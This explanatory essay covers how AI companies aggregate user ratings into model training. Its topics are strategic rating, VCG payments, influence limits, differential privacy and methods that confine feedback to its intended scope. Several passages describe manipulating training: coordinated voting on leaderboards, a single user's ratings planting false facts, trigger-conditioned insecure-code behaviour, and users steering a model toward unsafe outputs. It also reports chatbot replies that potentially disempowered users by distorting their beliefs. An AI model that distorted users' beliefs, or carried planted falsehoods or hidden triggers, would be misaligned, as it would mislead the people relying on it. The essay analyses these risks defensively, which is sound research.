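The menu test is exact, but it doesn't produce a list of the rules that pass it. Economists have been trying for decades to describe every strategyproof rule for people who weigh uncertain outcomes, even with only a few alternatives. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore study two families of rules that they can describe fully.

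### A separate vote on each question

In the first family, the company holds a separate vote on each pair of answers the model will have to choose between. It works out which answer each rater would prefer and combines these votes using, for example, a simple majority, a two-thirds threshold or a probability that rises with support. The rule may differ between questions. An extra vote for an answer must never make it less likely to be chosen, and an answer that everyone prefers must always win.

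A person's best strategy is to vote honestly on every question. A vote has a direction but no strength, and it affects only the question it is cast on, while a person's total welfare is the sum of their welfare on each question.

The drawback is that people can't give up a question they barely care about to get their way on one that matters to them. Suppose three raters face three yes-or-no questions. Each rater gains 3 from a yes on one question, a different one for each rater, and loses 1 from a yes on each of the other two. The majority vote is no on every question, two to one. Yet all three raters would prefer a yes on every question, with a net gain of 1 each. The rule guarantees a good result when people have identical preferences, but when preferences differ, it can pick an outcome that everyone would like to replace.

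### A randomly chosen rater

The second family is random dictatorship, which follows one randomly drawn rater. A rater's report matters only if they are drawn, and then honesty gets them exactly what they want. This holds even if some raters are more likely to be drawn than others and nobody knows the chances, as long as people's reports don't affect the chances of being drawn. Random dictatorship is also a special case of voting by question, in which the probability of an answer equals its share of the votes.

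Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single set of parameters can give everyone the same expected welfare as the lottery, or come arbitrarily close to it, so a company doesn't need to store a separate model for each rater. On a question that divides raters 60 to 40, the model might give the majority's answer 60% of the time and the minority's answer 40% of the time.

The loss in average welfare was substantial in the four datasets described earlier. In the three-question example, random dictatorship produces a yes answer a third of the time, and all three raters do slightly worse than they would if the model flipped a coin.

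Ordinary training is close to this rule under some conditions. If the training questions match those the model later faces, and the model gives each answer as often as raters chose it, the model has the same impact as one that copies a random rater's choice on each question. Nobody can then gain by lying if raters always choose the answer they prefer. But if raters choose less consistently between answers they value almost equally, as in the Bradley–Terry model, they can gain by exaggerating their preferences. Someone who slightly prefers warm answers, and would honestly pick them 60% of the time, does better by picking them every time.

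In the Borda example, raters could gain by lying about c because training pushes the model towards one winner among three answers, so a lie about c and b can decide whether a wins. Here, the model chooses between two answers at a time and reproduces the raters' vote shares, so a lie about one pair doesn't help with another.

### Why these rules can beat 1/k

With 2,387 raters, 1/k is about 0.04%, yet random dictatorship achieved 74% of the best average welfare on the language-model data. The 1/k bound is for the worst-case preferences that k people could have, and real people agree much more than that. The bound doesn't rule out a strategyproof rule doing well when most raters want similar things.

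The median of fitted rewards and voting by question avoid the awkward case in another way. In the proof of the bound, a model can give one answer more often only by giving others less often. Kleine Buening and colleagues exclude this trade-off with their box assumption, which lets the model raise any feature without lowering another. Wojtowicz and colleagues break the model's behaviour into choices between two answers, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies only to three or more possible outcomes. Their assumption that preferences are linear also rules out many of the preferences that the theorem must allow, which is why rules other than random dictatorship remain possible.

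Whether these escapes work for a chatbot depends on how well their assumptions describe it. An open question has a vast number of possible replies, which resemble the rival answers in the proof more than a list of separate two-way choices. A company could still use voting by question for narrower decisions, such as whether to add a safety warning or end with a follow-up question.

### Do ordinary users rate strategically?

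No published study appears to have measured whether chatbot users misreport their preferences to change a shared model. The closest evidence on individuals is from 2024 and is about other systems.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues had 750 people listen to songs on a custom music player. Participants told that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it relied mainly on listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted their behaviour on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked, to avoid seeing too much of the same, and others kept separate accounts for different moods.

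These people were mostly shaping their own recommendations, so they would get the whole benefit. The researchers told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half only that their behaviour would help the system learn about people's tastes in music. The two groups behaved differently on almost every measure, so people may be less inclined to rate strategically when their ratings are pooled. A single rating among a million can move the mean by at most a millionth of the scale, so a selfish user has almost nothing to gain from lying.

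Some people will give up money to influence an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, ran five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who knew their decisions would train an AI rejected more unfair offers, apparently to teach it to be fair. This strategic behavior isn't necessarily harmful, since a company may learn more from what people want an AI to do than from what they would accept themselves.

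Ratings can mislead a company even when nobody rates strategically. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude and found that users tended to rate favourably conversations that had the potential to disempower them, for instance by distorting their beliefs. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Still, a strategyproof rule would not fix this problem, because these users were probably reporting honestly what they liked at the time.

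Coordinated groups have more to gain than individuals because together they can change the result. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that related systems are vulnerable, but not how often anyone exploits them. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that selective voting could shift the rankings on LMArena, the public site formerly called Chatbot Arena. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated the system X uses to attach fact-checks to posts, and found that a coordinated group making up about 20% of raters could suppress all the helpful notes it targeted. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that, to guard against manipulation, X looks for accounts with suspiciously similar ratings and checks note scores against ratings it has specifically requested from contributors.

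Training a chatbot on ratings differs from both systems because users normally rate replies to their own prompts and can't see what others have rated. This makes it harder for users to coordinate, and harder for outsiders to detect when they do. In the experiment on small open models described earlier, one user's votes changed what a model stated as fact, which suggests that a group might not need to be large if nobody else rates the same subject. An and Du list resistance to coalitions with realistic limits on their size and information among the field's open problems.

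A strategyproof rule gives only partial protection against such groups. Under the median, the members of a group can't all gain by lying together, but one person can gain by opening extra accounts. If the third user adds two accounts that also report 0.5, the five reports are 0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the median moves from 0.4 to 0.5 even though every report is truthful. Under random dictatorship, the two extra accounts raise the third user's chance of deciding the outcome from one in three to three in five. A company that adopts either rule still needs a way to tell how many people are behind its ratings.

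## Can prices or limits make raters account for their effect on others?

The two standard economic remedies for an externality are to charge people according to the harm they cause and to limit how much harm anyone may cause. A company could apply either to ratings, by charging people for the effect of their feedback on others or by limiting how far one person's feedback can move the model.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment

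The best-known price of this kind is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, which takes its name from three economists. Each person reports how much every possible outcome is worth to them, and the organiser picks the outcome with the highest total. Person i then pays

payment of i = (highest total welfare the others could have had) − (total welfare the others get)

where both totals use the values that the others reported. In the three-user example, the mean of the reported lengths gives the lowest total loss, so VCG would pick it too. The first user pays 0.045, the second 0.005 and the third 0.020. These are the costs to the other two users that we calculated earlier.

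The first term in the formula doesn't depend on what i reports. Apart from that fixed amount, i ends up with their own welfare plus everyone else's reported welfare, so i wants the outcome that maximises this sum. If i reports honestly, the organiser picks that outcome, so i can't do better by lying.

The table adds each user's loss from the wrong length to the payment they owe:

| Reports | Length | First user | Second user | Third user |
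|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 0.3 | 0.135 | 0.015 | 0.060 |
| Third user reports 1 instead of 0.5 | 0.467 | 0.327 | 0.007 | 0.143 |
| Second and third users report 0.5 and 0.6 instead of 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.367 | 0.202 | 0.010 | 0.045 |

The third user gained by reporting 1 when there were no payments, but with payments the same lie more than doubles that user's total cost. Unlike the median rule, VCG also keeps the length that is best for the group. The 1/k limit on the welfare that strategyproof methods can guarantee doesn't apply here, because people can also use money to express how much they care.

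The last row of the table shows that VCG protects only against people who lie alone. If the second and third users both exaggerate a little, each makes the other's lie cheaper, and both are better off than if they had been honest. The first user gets longer answers and pays more.

### Payments in model training

Such payments are easiest to imagine when a few organisations buy training together. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a company that trains one model for several groups, such as the departments of a firm or the hospitals in a city. Each group reports its size and a reward model that represents its preferences. The company then maximises the groups' total welfare minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

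Sun and colleagues proved that, without payments, groups can usually gain by lying. A group that gives every answer a score above zero but likes some answers more than others can report a lower score for its least favourite answer and get a model it prefers, whatever the other groups report. With a VCG payment that takes the drift penalty into account, a group does best by reporting its preferences and size truthfully. If the company's measurements of the rewards are off by at most e, a group of w people can gain at most 2we by misreporting its preferences.

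The researchers simulated this with two groups and Llama-2 7B, a small open model. In one task, the first group cared about harmlessness and the second about humour. A group could exaggerate its size or how far its preferences differed from the other group's. Either lie got the group a model it liked better, but raised its payment by more than it gained. The candidate models were blends of two models, each trained on one group's preferences, and no real organisation took part.

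Calculating the payments exactly requires retraining the model without each group, so ten groups need ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company could look for the best alternative among versions of the model it saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but weakens the guarantee of honesty. Or it could stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but can produce negative payments, meaning the company owes the group money.

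*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to individual raters. Each rater divides 100% between the answers instead of picking one. In the paper's example, the company takes the lowest share that anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose one rater gives answer A 60% and everyone else gives it 20%. If all of them are honest, A ends up with a third. If the lone rater claims 87%, A ends up with the 60% that rater wanted, however many others disagree.

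To prevent this, Park and colleagues choose the shares that minimise the total distance from everyone's reports, and charge each rater for the extra distance their report causes for the others. They prove that each rater then does best by reporting honestly. They suggest that a government could impose the charge as a tax, or that a company could include it in its annotators' pay. Their experiments did not test how raters would respond to the charge.

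Both schemes assume that people can report their preferences in full. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) instead infer each person's preferences from K comparisons and calculate payments from these estimates. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, so asking for four times as many comparisons roughly halves it.

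The method was tested on simulated households that receive money for changing when they use electricity. After 1,000 comparisons, which few chatbot users would complete, the lies tested gained a household at most 0.03 units of utility, compared with 0.22 if each household received the cost it claimed.

### Why charging ordinary users would be difficult

Chatbot users aren't paid to rate responses, and few do. Charging them would probably drive most of those raters away. A company could instead give every rater a fixed reward and subtract the VCG payment from it, since a fixed reward doesn't change which report is best for the rater. That could work for paid annotators, but rewarding ordinary users would give them a reason to open extra accounts.

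The payment would also work poorly for corrections. VCG assumes that people know what each outcome is worth to them, which is reasonable for the length of an answer but not for a date they cannot check. It also charges users but never pays them, so a user who corrects the date would receive nothing for helping others. Peer-prediction methods might suit corrections better, since they use payments to encourage honest reports when nobody can immediately check the truth (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). However, the simplest of these methods pay people for agreeing with one another, so someone who noticed an error that everyone else missed would lose money by reporting it.

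The formula also leaves out people who never rate, because it counts only harm to those who reported their preferences. When ten silent users wanted a length of 0.5, the first user's rating harmed them by a total of 0.375, but the first user would still pay only 0.045.

How much people offer to pay depends on what they can afford as well as how much they care. In the Pell Grant example, suppose one unit of welfare is worth $1 to a poorer student and $3 to a richer one. Among 100 students, the 20 poorer students who need the information would offer $200 in total to include it, and the 80 richer students would offer $240 to leave it out. The chatbot would leave it out, although including it gives higher average welfare. Sun and colleagues put every group's rewards on the same scale, so no group can gain influence by claiming more is at stake for each of its members. But their proof assumes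 that a unit of reward is worth the same amount of money to every group.

Comparisons alone can't put a monetary value on preferences either, because they don't separate strong preferences from consistent choices. Landolt and colleagues therefore assume that the organiser already knows how consistently each person chooses. They also note that VCG payments generally don't sum to zero. In the three-user example, the company collects 0.07, and if it returned the money in equal shares, each user would have a reason to change their report to make the others pay more.

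With a million raters, a company would have to estimate the payments with influence functions, and errors in the estimates would distort the incentives. In the three-user example, a company using the influence estimate would charge the first user 0.06 instead of 0.045. That user would then do better by reporting a length of about 0.08 than by honestly reporting 0.

VCG payments therefore suit a small group of organisations that already pay for a shared model. For a chatbot with millions of users, limits are more practical because the company can apply them without knowing anyone's preferences or collecting money.

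### Equal weight per person

The simplest limit is to give every person the same total weight, however many ratings they submit. Suppose one user gives 200 of the 1,000 ratings in a pool and 800 others give one each. If every rating counts equally, the first user has 20% of the influence. If the company instead divides the weight of each rating by the number of ratings submitted by the user who gave it, the first user's share falls to 1/801, or about 0.12%.

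If training sets answer length to the weighted mean of the ratings, the heavy rater could previously shift it by up to a fifth of the scale. With equal weights, they can shift it by at most about an eight-hundredth. Unlike a VCG payment, this limit applies whether the user's influence would have hurt other people or helped them.

Equal weighting can therefore waste useful feedback. If the user's 200 ratings correct 200 different errors, each counts for only 1/200 of a vote, even though the user never had more than one vote on any question. A company could avoid this by equalising weights separately for each subject or type of behaviour, but it would then have to decide which ratings are about the same thing, much as it must decide which answers are near-duplicates.

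Limiting each person's share of the total feedback also gives little protection on subjects that hardly anyone rates. If only one user rates answers about an obscure town, that user still supplies all the feedback on it and could plant a false claim, as in the MIT experiment.

### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

A stronger limit comes from differential privacy, which researchers developed to stop outsiders from learning about individuals from the results of a calculation. It works by adding randomness. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, define it for training on ratings. Take any two pools that differ only in one person's ratings, and any set O of models that training might produce. Training is (ε, δ)-private at the user level if

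P(the first pool gives a model in O) ≤ e^ε × P(the second pool gives a model in O) + δ

ε limits how much one person can change the probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Most earlier work on ratings protects only one rating at a time. The user-level definition covers everything a person submits, so it also limits the effect of someone who gives hundreds of ratings.

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one person can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. This also limits what they can gain by lying. A person's expected welfare is the average of their welfare over all the models that training might produce, weighted by probability. Since no lie can raise any of those probabilities by more than about 10.5%, no lie can raise expected welfare by more than about 10.5%, provided welfare is never negative. McSherry and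 Talwar first made this connection in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007), and their result holds whatever people's preferences are.

They also showed that the protection extends to coalitions, but it weakens quickly as the coalition grows because the members' factors multiply. Fifty people acting together can change a probability by a factor of up to e^5, or about 148. If a harmful result has a probability of 0.1%, one person can raise it to about 0.11%, while fifty people might raise it to almost 15%. One person with fifty accounts can have the same effect if the company takes them for fifty people.

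McSherry and Talwar's own method is the exponential mechanism, which *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (2012) later extended to auctions of several items. It picks outcomes at random but makes better ones much more likely. For a vote between answers A and B, one version is

P(A wins) = σ(ε × (votes for A − votes for B) / 2)

where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula. With ε at 0.1 and 100 voters who favour A by 60 to 40, A wins only 73% of the time. With 1,000 voters and the same split, it wins more than 99.99% of the time. The randomness that hides one person's vote hardly matters in a large crowd, but it can overturn the result in a small one.

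The bound limits what a user can gain from honest ratings as much as from dishonest ones, so users have little reason to lie but also little selfish reason to rate at all. If users understood this, a company that already receives too few corrections could receive even fewer.

### The cost in accuracy

To make ratings private, a company could randomly reverse some of them before training. This works reasonably well for protecting one rating at a time, but Zhang and colleagues show that it works badly for protecting all of a user's ratings together. To protect someone who gives m ratings, the company has to divide the privacy parameter ε by m. With ε at 8 and 50 ratings per user, it would reverse 46% of the ratings, which leaves little information. Under this method, collecting more ratings from each person makes the reward model less accurate.

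Their alternative first averages each user's effect on the reward model, then adds noise to the combined update. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 users who each contributed 50 comparisons. With ε at 3, the privately trained version of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, beat the version without preference training only 39% of the time, so the private training made it worse. With ε at 8, it won 63% of the time, and the method did better than the other user-level methods they tested.

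At these settings, the guarantee provides almost no protection against lying. An ε of 3 allows one person to change a probability by a factor of up to 20, and an ε of 8 by a factor of up to nearly 3,000. A real user would probably have far less influence, but a company couldn't rely on the theorem to rule out manipulation.

More users would reduce the error from the added noise, which is proportional to 1/(nε) in Zhang and colleagues' formula, where n is the number of users. Reducing ε from 8 to 0.1 while keeping that error the same would take 80 times as many users, or 144,000 instead of 1,800. A popular chatbot has far more users than that. But the formula applies to simple reward models that use fixed features, so it is only a rough guide to commercial training.

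Protecting the privacy of single ratings can also make a model less accurate and slower to train. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, first tried the standard approach, which limits the size of each example's update and adds noise to every parameter. Even with ε at 16, a very weak privacy setting, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct picked the answer people preferred only 55% of the time, versus 64% after ordinary training. Training also took six times as long.

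Much of that noise is unnecessary if the company needs to hide only which answer the rater chose, not the text of the conversation. Reversing a choice between two known answers changes a DPO update along a single line in parameter space. Jiang and colleagues therefore multiply each example's loss by a random number that averages 1 and is sometimes negative. A single update may move the model in the wrong direction, but the average update across many examples is correct. They report that this method, PrivDPO, consistently balances privacy and quality better than the private alternatives they tested, on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

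However, PrivDPO protects only one rating at a time. Someone who changes 50 ratings could change a probability by a factor of up to e^(50ε), so the method doesn't set a useful limit on heavy raters. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) instead adds privacy only while training the reward model. If the later stages don't reuse the ratings, the guarantee carries over to the finished chat model.

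### Manipulators and people with a justified complaint

Limiting each rater's influence to protect privacy reduces accuracy less when many people rate, so the harm falls mainly on subjects that few people rate. Suppose twenty users of a rare medicine report that the model's answer about it is dangerous, and nobody else rates that answer. Under the exponential mechanism with ε at 0.1, their unanimous votes would change the model's answer only 73% of the time. If the company weakened the limit enough for these twenty people to change the answer reliably, twenty people who wanted to plant a false answer could do the same.

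Methods designed to resist false ratings have the same problem. Suppose 90 raters want a length of 0.3 and ten want a length of 1. The mean is 0.37, but it falls to 0.3 if the company ignores the highest and lowest tenth of reports. That is right if the ten are manipulators, but wrong if they need detailed answers that the others don't. The reports are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only the reports can distinguish them.

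Zhang and colleagues' method also filters out unusual users, because it needs less noise when the remaining users resemble one another. It first checks whether about 80% of all pairs of users are close to each other, and stops training if they aren't. If training continues, it always drops a user whose average update is close to those of fewer than half the users in the batch. If users split into two sharply different camps, a minority of up to about 11% would be dropped entirely, while a larger minority would stop the training. Zhang and colleagues assume that all users share one underlying reward function, so that large differences between them are mostly random variation. When a chatbot's users really do want different things, a filter based on that assumption removes the people whose treatment is in question.

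Some robust methods, such as Robust DPO, make the milder assumption that labels are sometimes wrong at random, and correct for those errors. Rawat classes Robust DPO among the methods that leave the underlying welfare question unchanged. It can stop careless clicking from distorting the model, but a minority's consistent choices aren't random errors.

A company can avoid part of this problem by applying limits only to matters of taste. When a complaint concerns a fact, the company can check the answer and train on what it finds. If the check is sound, one report of a dangerous dose would be enough to get it corrected, and fifty accounts insisting on a false dose would have no effect. Checking facts can't settle a small group's complaint about how the model talks to its members or what the model leaves out. To learn whether most of the group shares such a complaint, the company would have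 to ask other members directly, which would also make it harder for a few accounts to pose as the whole group.

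## Can training decide how widely a rating should apply?

A limit on influence controls how far one rating can move the model, but not which conversations the change affects. Suppose a user gives a thumbs down to a long email the model drafted to their boss. They may want shorter emails to this boss, shorter work emails in general, or shorter answers to everything. The rating fits all three, so training has to infer which one the user meant. People who liked long answers lose them if the inferred scope is too wide, and the user has to repeat the complaint if it is too narrow.

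### Why a reward given in one setting spreads to others

Giving a reward in only one setting does not guarantee that the change will stay there. OpenAI did this with its Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins spread to other settings. Training on one answer also affects similar answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) shows that, for a reward model whose internal representations of answers stay fixed, this effect depends on how much the representations of the two answers overlap.

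Suppose a playful answer under the personality's prompt has a value of 1 on a general playfulness feature and 0.5 on a feature for playfulness under that prompt. A plain answer has neither feature. When a rater prefers the playful answer, training raises the weights on both features in proportion to their values. The score of a playful answer rises by 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 units under the prompt and by 1 unit, or 80% as much, without it. To confine the change to that prompt, the company would also need examples without the prompt where raters prefer the plain answer. These would lower the general weight and leave the specific one unchanged.

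The effects of training are sometimes confined to particular contexts. Training a model on insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learned to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. These models misbehaved on unrelated subjects only when the trigger was present.

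In their own experiments, Hunter and colleagues used prompts, examples, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to strengthen each of 24 traits in up to three models, then scored all 24 to see how changing one trait affected the others. On average, the other traits changed about a quarter as much as the intended one. Since each run could affect 23 other traits, the unintended changes in a typical run added up to about six times the intended change, although many of the traits overlap. Some side effects were unwelcome. For example, fine-tuning models to be more cooperative also made them more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

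These side effects were hard to foresee. When Claude Opus 5.5 forecast the effects of fine-tuning, its best forecasts correlated at about 0.35 with the results. Fine-tuning other models on the same trait predicted the results much better, at 0.71, so a company might learn more from a trial on a cheaper model than from asking an AI what to expect. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) cites a stranger case, in which a model took on a nineteenth-century persona after training on outdated names for birds, and notes that researchers have too few such examples to test their theories of when this happens.

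### Training on where feedback does not apply

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, supply the missing examples from outside the setting. Their method, Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization (C3PO), starts from one sentence of written feedback, such as a request that answers to specific Python coding questions contain only code. GPT-4 then writes two sets of prompts:

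- **In-scope prompts**, where the feedback applies, such as a request for a basic queue in Python.
- **Near-scope prompts**, which look related but where it doesn't apply, such as a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.

A third set, of out-of-scope prompts on unrelated subjects, comes from an existing dataset. The model answers all the prompts as it normally would, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Training minimises

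loss = DPO loss on in-scope pairs + λ₁ × imitation loss on out-of-scope answers + λ₂ × imitation loss on near-scope answers

The DPO term makes the model prefer its revised answers to its original ones. The imitation terms, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, train it to keep giving its original answers elsewhere.

Stephan and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B, a small open model, with 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in some contexts. The in-scope score below measures how much better the new answers followed the feedback than the original model's did, on a scale from −1 to 1. The other score is the average size of the change, in either direction, on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts.

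| Method | In-scope improvement | Change outside the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback placed in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The paper reports a 30% reduction in overgeneralisation compared with placing the feedback in the prompt, but the average scores in the table imply a reduction of 0.35 points, or about 70%. DPO without the imitation terms changed answers as much as prompting did where the feedback was irrelevant, and followed the feedback less well where it was relevant. The table's two columns aren't strictly comparable, because random differences between answers can cancel out in the first but always add to the second.

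When the researchers made the model match all its original word probabilities outside the scope, instead of only imitating its original answers, it followed the feedback much less well inside the scope. They also trained a separate set of added parameters for each of two pieces of feedback and summed the sets, with almost no loss in performance on either. They tested this on only ten pairs, far short of combining the feedback of millions of users.

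C3PO was tested on feedback that specified where it applied, an advantage that ordinary ratings don't provide. A thumbs down on an email to a boss doesn't indicate whether the rating applies only to such emails. GPT-4 would have to infer the scope before writing the prompts, and C3PO would then confine the change to that scope, even if it was wrong.

### Learning from the user's next message

A user's next message often reveals more than a vote. Kleine Buening and colleagues, in their work on learning from user interactions, use it through a method called self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). After the user responds, the model scores its previous answer again with that response in view. Each token of the answer gets the training signal

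signal = log(probability of the token given the conversation and the next message / probability given the conversation alone)

If a token's probability falls from 60% to 15% once the model has seen the user's complaint, the signal is log 0.25, or about −1.4, and training makes the token less likely. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and objects. Given the objection, the words after "yes" become less likely, so training teaches the model to leave them out from the start. When the next message changes the subject, the probabilities barely move, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

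The method can adapt a model quickly. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to summarise posts for one simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. A judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. Another language model acted as both the user and the judge, so real people's preferences might be harder to learn. In a further test, the user's tastes reversed after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed what it had learned.

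This speed is useful if the model serves one person. If the messages before and after the switch had come from two users of a shared model, the second user would have erased what the first had taught it, and everyone else would have received casual summaries and then formal ones. With many users, other people's messages would dilute any one user's, except on subjects that hardly anyone else raises. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, because SDPO cannot distinguish a harmless signal from an adversarial one.

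SDPO has no counterpart to C3PO's imitation terms. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks the model to rewrite a work email more formally, and the researchers expect the model to learn to write formal work emails. Nothing in the training signal would stop it from writing more formal birthday messages too. How far the change spreads depends on which situations the model already treats as alike.

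### Separating requirements from refinements

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes SLIFT, a method that tries to decide how widely each remark should apply before training on it. The model first splits a user's message into single points, since one message may contain a correction, a preference and a new request. It then applies an omission test, classifying each point by whether a fully valid answer to the original task could have left it out.

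| Class | Test | Example | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | Every fully valid answer must satisfy the point | Correcting a wrong fact | Changes default behaviour |
| Spec | A valid answer may satisfy it or not | Asking for an analogy with a kitchen | Teaches an optional refinement |
| Null | The point asks for no compatible property of the answer | Asking for an unrelated poem | None |

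Let V be the set of fully valid answers to the task and V_c the set of those that also satisfy point c. The point is a Fix if V_c = V, and a Spec if V_c is smaller than V but not empty. In the vegan pasta example, the user's remark would be a Spec, because a recipe with cheese is a valid answer to the original request. Li and colleagues instruct the model not to treat the fact that a user made a point as evidence that the task required it. A reaction that requests no change counts as Null, so this system would learn nothing from a bare thumbs down.

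SLIFT sends the two useful classes to separate adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a frozen model. One adapter, the Generalist, learns the Fixes through a version of SDPO with an extra term that keeps it close to the original model's behaviour. The other, the Specialist, receives only the task and the Generalist's answer. It either keeps the answer or names a missing refinement that suits the task, in which case the Generalist revises the answer once.

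In a sample of real conversations, Li and colleagues' system classed 19.4% of points as Fix, 42.9% as Spec and 37.7% as Null. By this test, only about a fifth of what users write supports a change to default behaviour. Don-Yehiya and colleagues got nearly half when they asked whether feedback should apply to everyone with the same question. Their data excluded most of what SLIFT would call Null, but that doesn't explain the whole gap, since Fixes make up only 31% of SLIFT's points even without the Nulls. The results also differ because the two studies asked different questions, and a correction can be worth making for everyone even if an answer without it would have been valid.

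After training on 15,000 of these real exchanges, Qwen3-8B followed all the instructions in 86.4% of test prompts, up from 82.6%. Its win rate on open-ended questions rose from 44.5% to 47.7%, and its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. Training with SDPO on the same exchanges, without the sorting, made the model worse on all four of the researchers' measures. This conflicts with Kleine Buening and colleagues' results, in which SDPO improved the same model's scores for instruction-following and open-ended answers, even when it was trained on unfiltered conversations. Li and colleagues used different conversations and trained only an adapter, and it is unclear which difference matters.

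They also removed parts of SLIFT one at a time. These are the results for a second model, Ministral3-14B:

| Version | Simulated feedback benchmark | Instruction-following | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 53.2 | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| One class for the whole message | 51.3 | 67.9 | 65.2 |
| Classes assigned without seeing the task | 50.7 | 67.3 | 64.0 |
| Fix and Spec both sent to the Generalist | 51.1 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
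| Spec discarded | 51.4 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| Specialist never trained to keep an answer | 50.9 | 57.6 | 64.1 |

The last row has the largest drop, 12 points on instruction-following. A Specialist trained without examples of leaving an answer alone makes changes that violate instructions the original answer followed. It needs such examples in training, much as C3PO needs prompts where nothing should change.

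The evidence that optional refinements do harm as defaults is weaker. Ministral scored about the same whether they were made part of its default behaviour or discarded. Qwen3-8B scored lower when they were made defaults than when they were discarded, by 1.5 points on instruction-following and 2.4 on open-ended answers. These benchmarks show that sorting feedback makes better training data, but not how much it reduces the externality, because none of them tests whether one user's preference reached another user who didn't share it.

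### Reward models that take context into account

Another approach is to keep the context with the rating. If a reward model also receives a description of the context, it can score a long answer highly for a lawyer drafting a contract and poorly for someone reading on a phone.

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) found that preference models generally benefit from added context but sometimes ignore it. Training on pairs of answers whose ranking reverses when the context changes helped greatly. A model can't do well on these pairs by learning which answer is better in general.

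Often nobody has described the context, so the model has to infer it from a few of the rater's earlier choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) does this by giving the model the differences between the answers in each earlier pair and the person's choice. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) also has the model predict a distribution over the probability that one answer is preferred to the other, to represent its uncertainty.

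In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models of this kind learn what a person likes. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a user's earlier comparisons, so that the comparisons described someone with the opposite tastes. About 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The models did use the earlier comparisons, since including them raised accuracy on one dataset's training examples from 48% to 97%. But they may have relied on clues such as which subjects the user had asked about, and a reward model that does this will misjudge anyone who asks about the same subjects but wants something different.

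Wang and colleagues' remedy turns each earlier comparison into a small, temporary change to the reward model's parameters for that user:

new weights = old weights + η × v × (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, v is a direction linked to higher scores, and η is the step size. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the change, so the change always depends on which answer the person chose. The method was up to 5.85 percentage points more accurate than the best alternatives.

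Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) propose in *Context Matters* that people's preferences often stay the same while the context changes how much each feature matters. In their robotics example, a person always puts safety before efficiency, but a robot's distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. A reward model that learns the preference separately from the effects of context doesn't have to relearn the preference in each new setting. Twelve people taught a robot their own preferences this way. A chatbot user's wish for caution might similarly matter more for questions about medicine than about films, though nobody appears to have tested this method on language models.

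A context-dependent reward model determines only which answers earn a reward. The company then uses those rewards to train a chat model that uses the same parameters in every context, so a habit rewarded in one context can still spread to others, as the goblins did.

### Confining updates within the network

Developers can instead control which parameters a piece of training data changes. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a general method in which the developer multiplies each training example's update to each part of the network by a chosen number. A zero blocks the update to that part. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also trains the model on ordinary data with the part reserved for the routed data switched off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.

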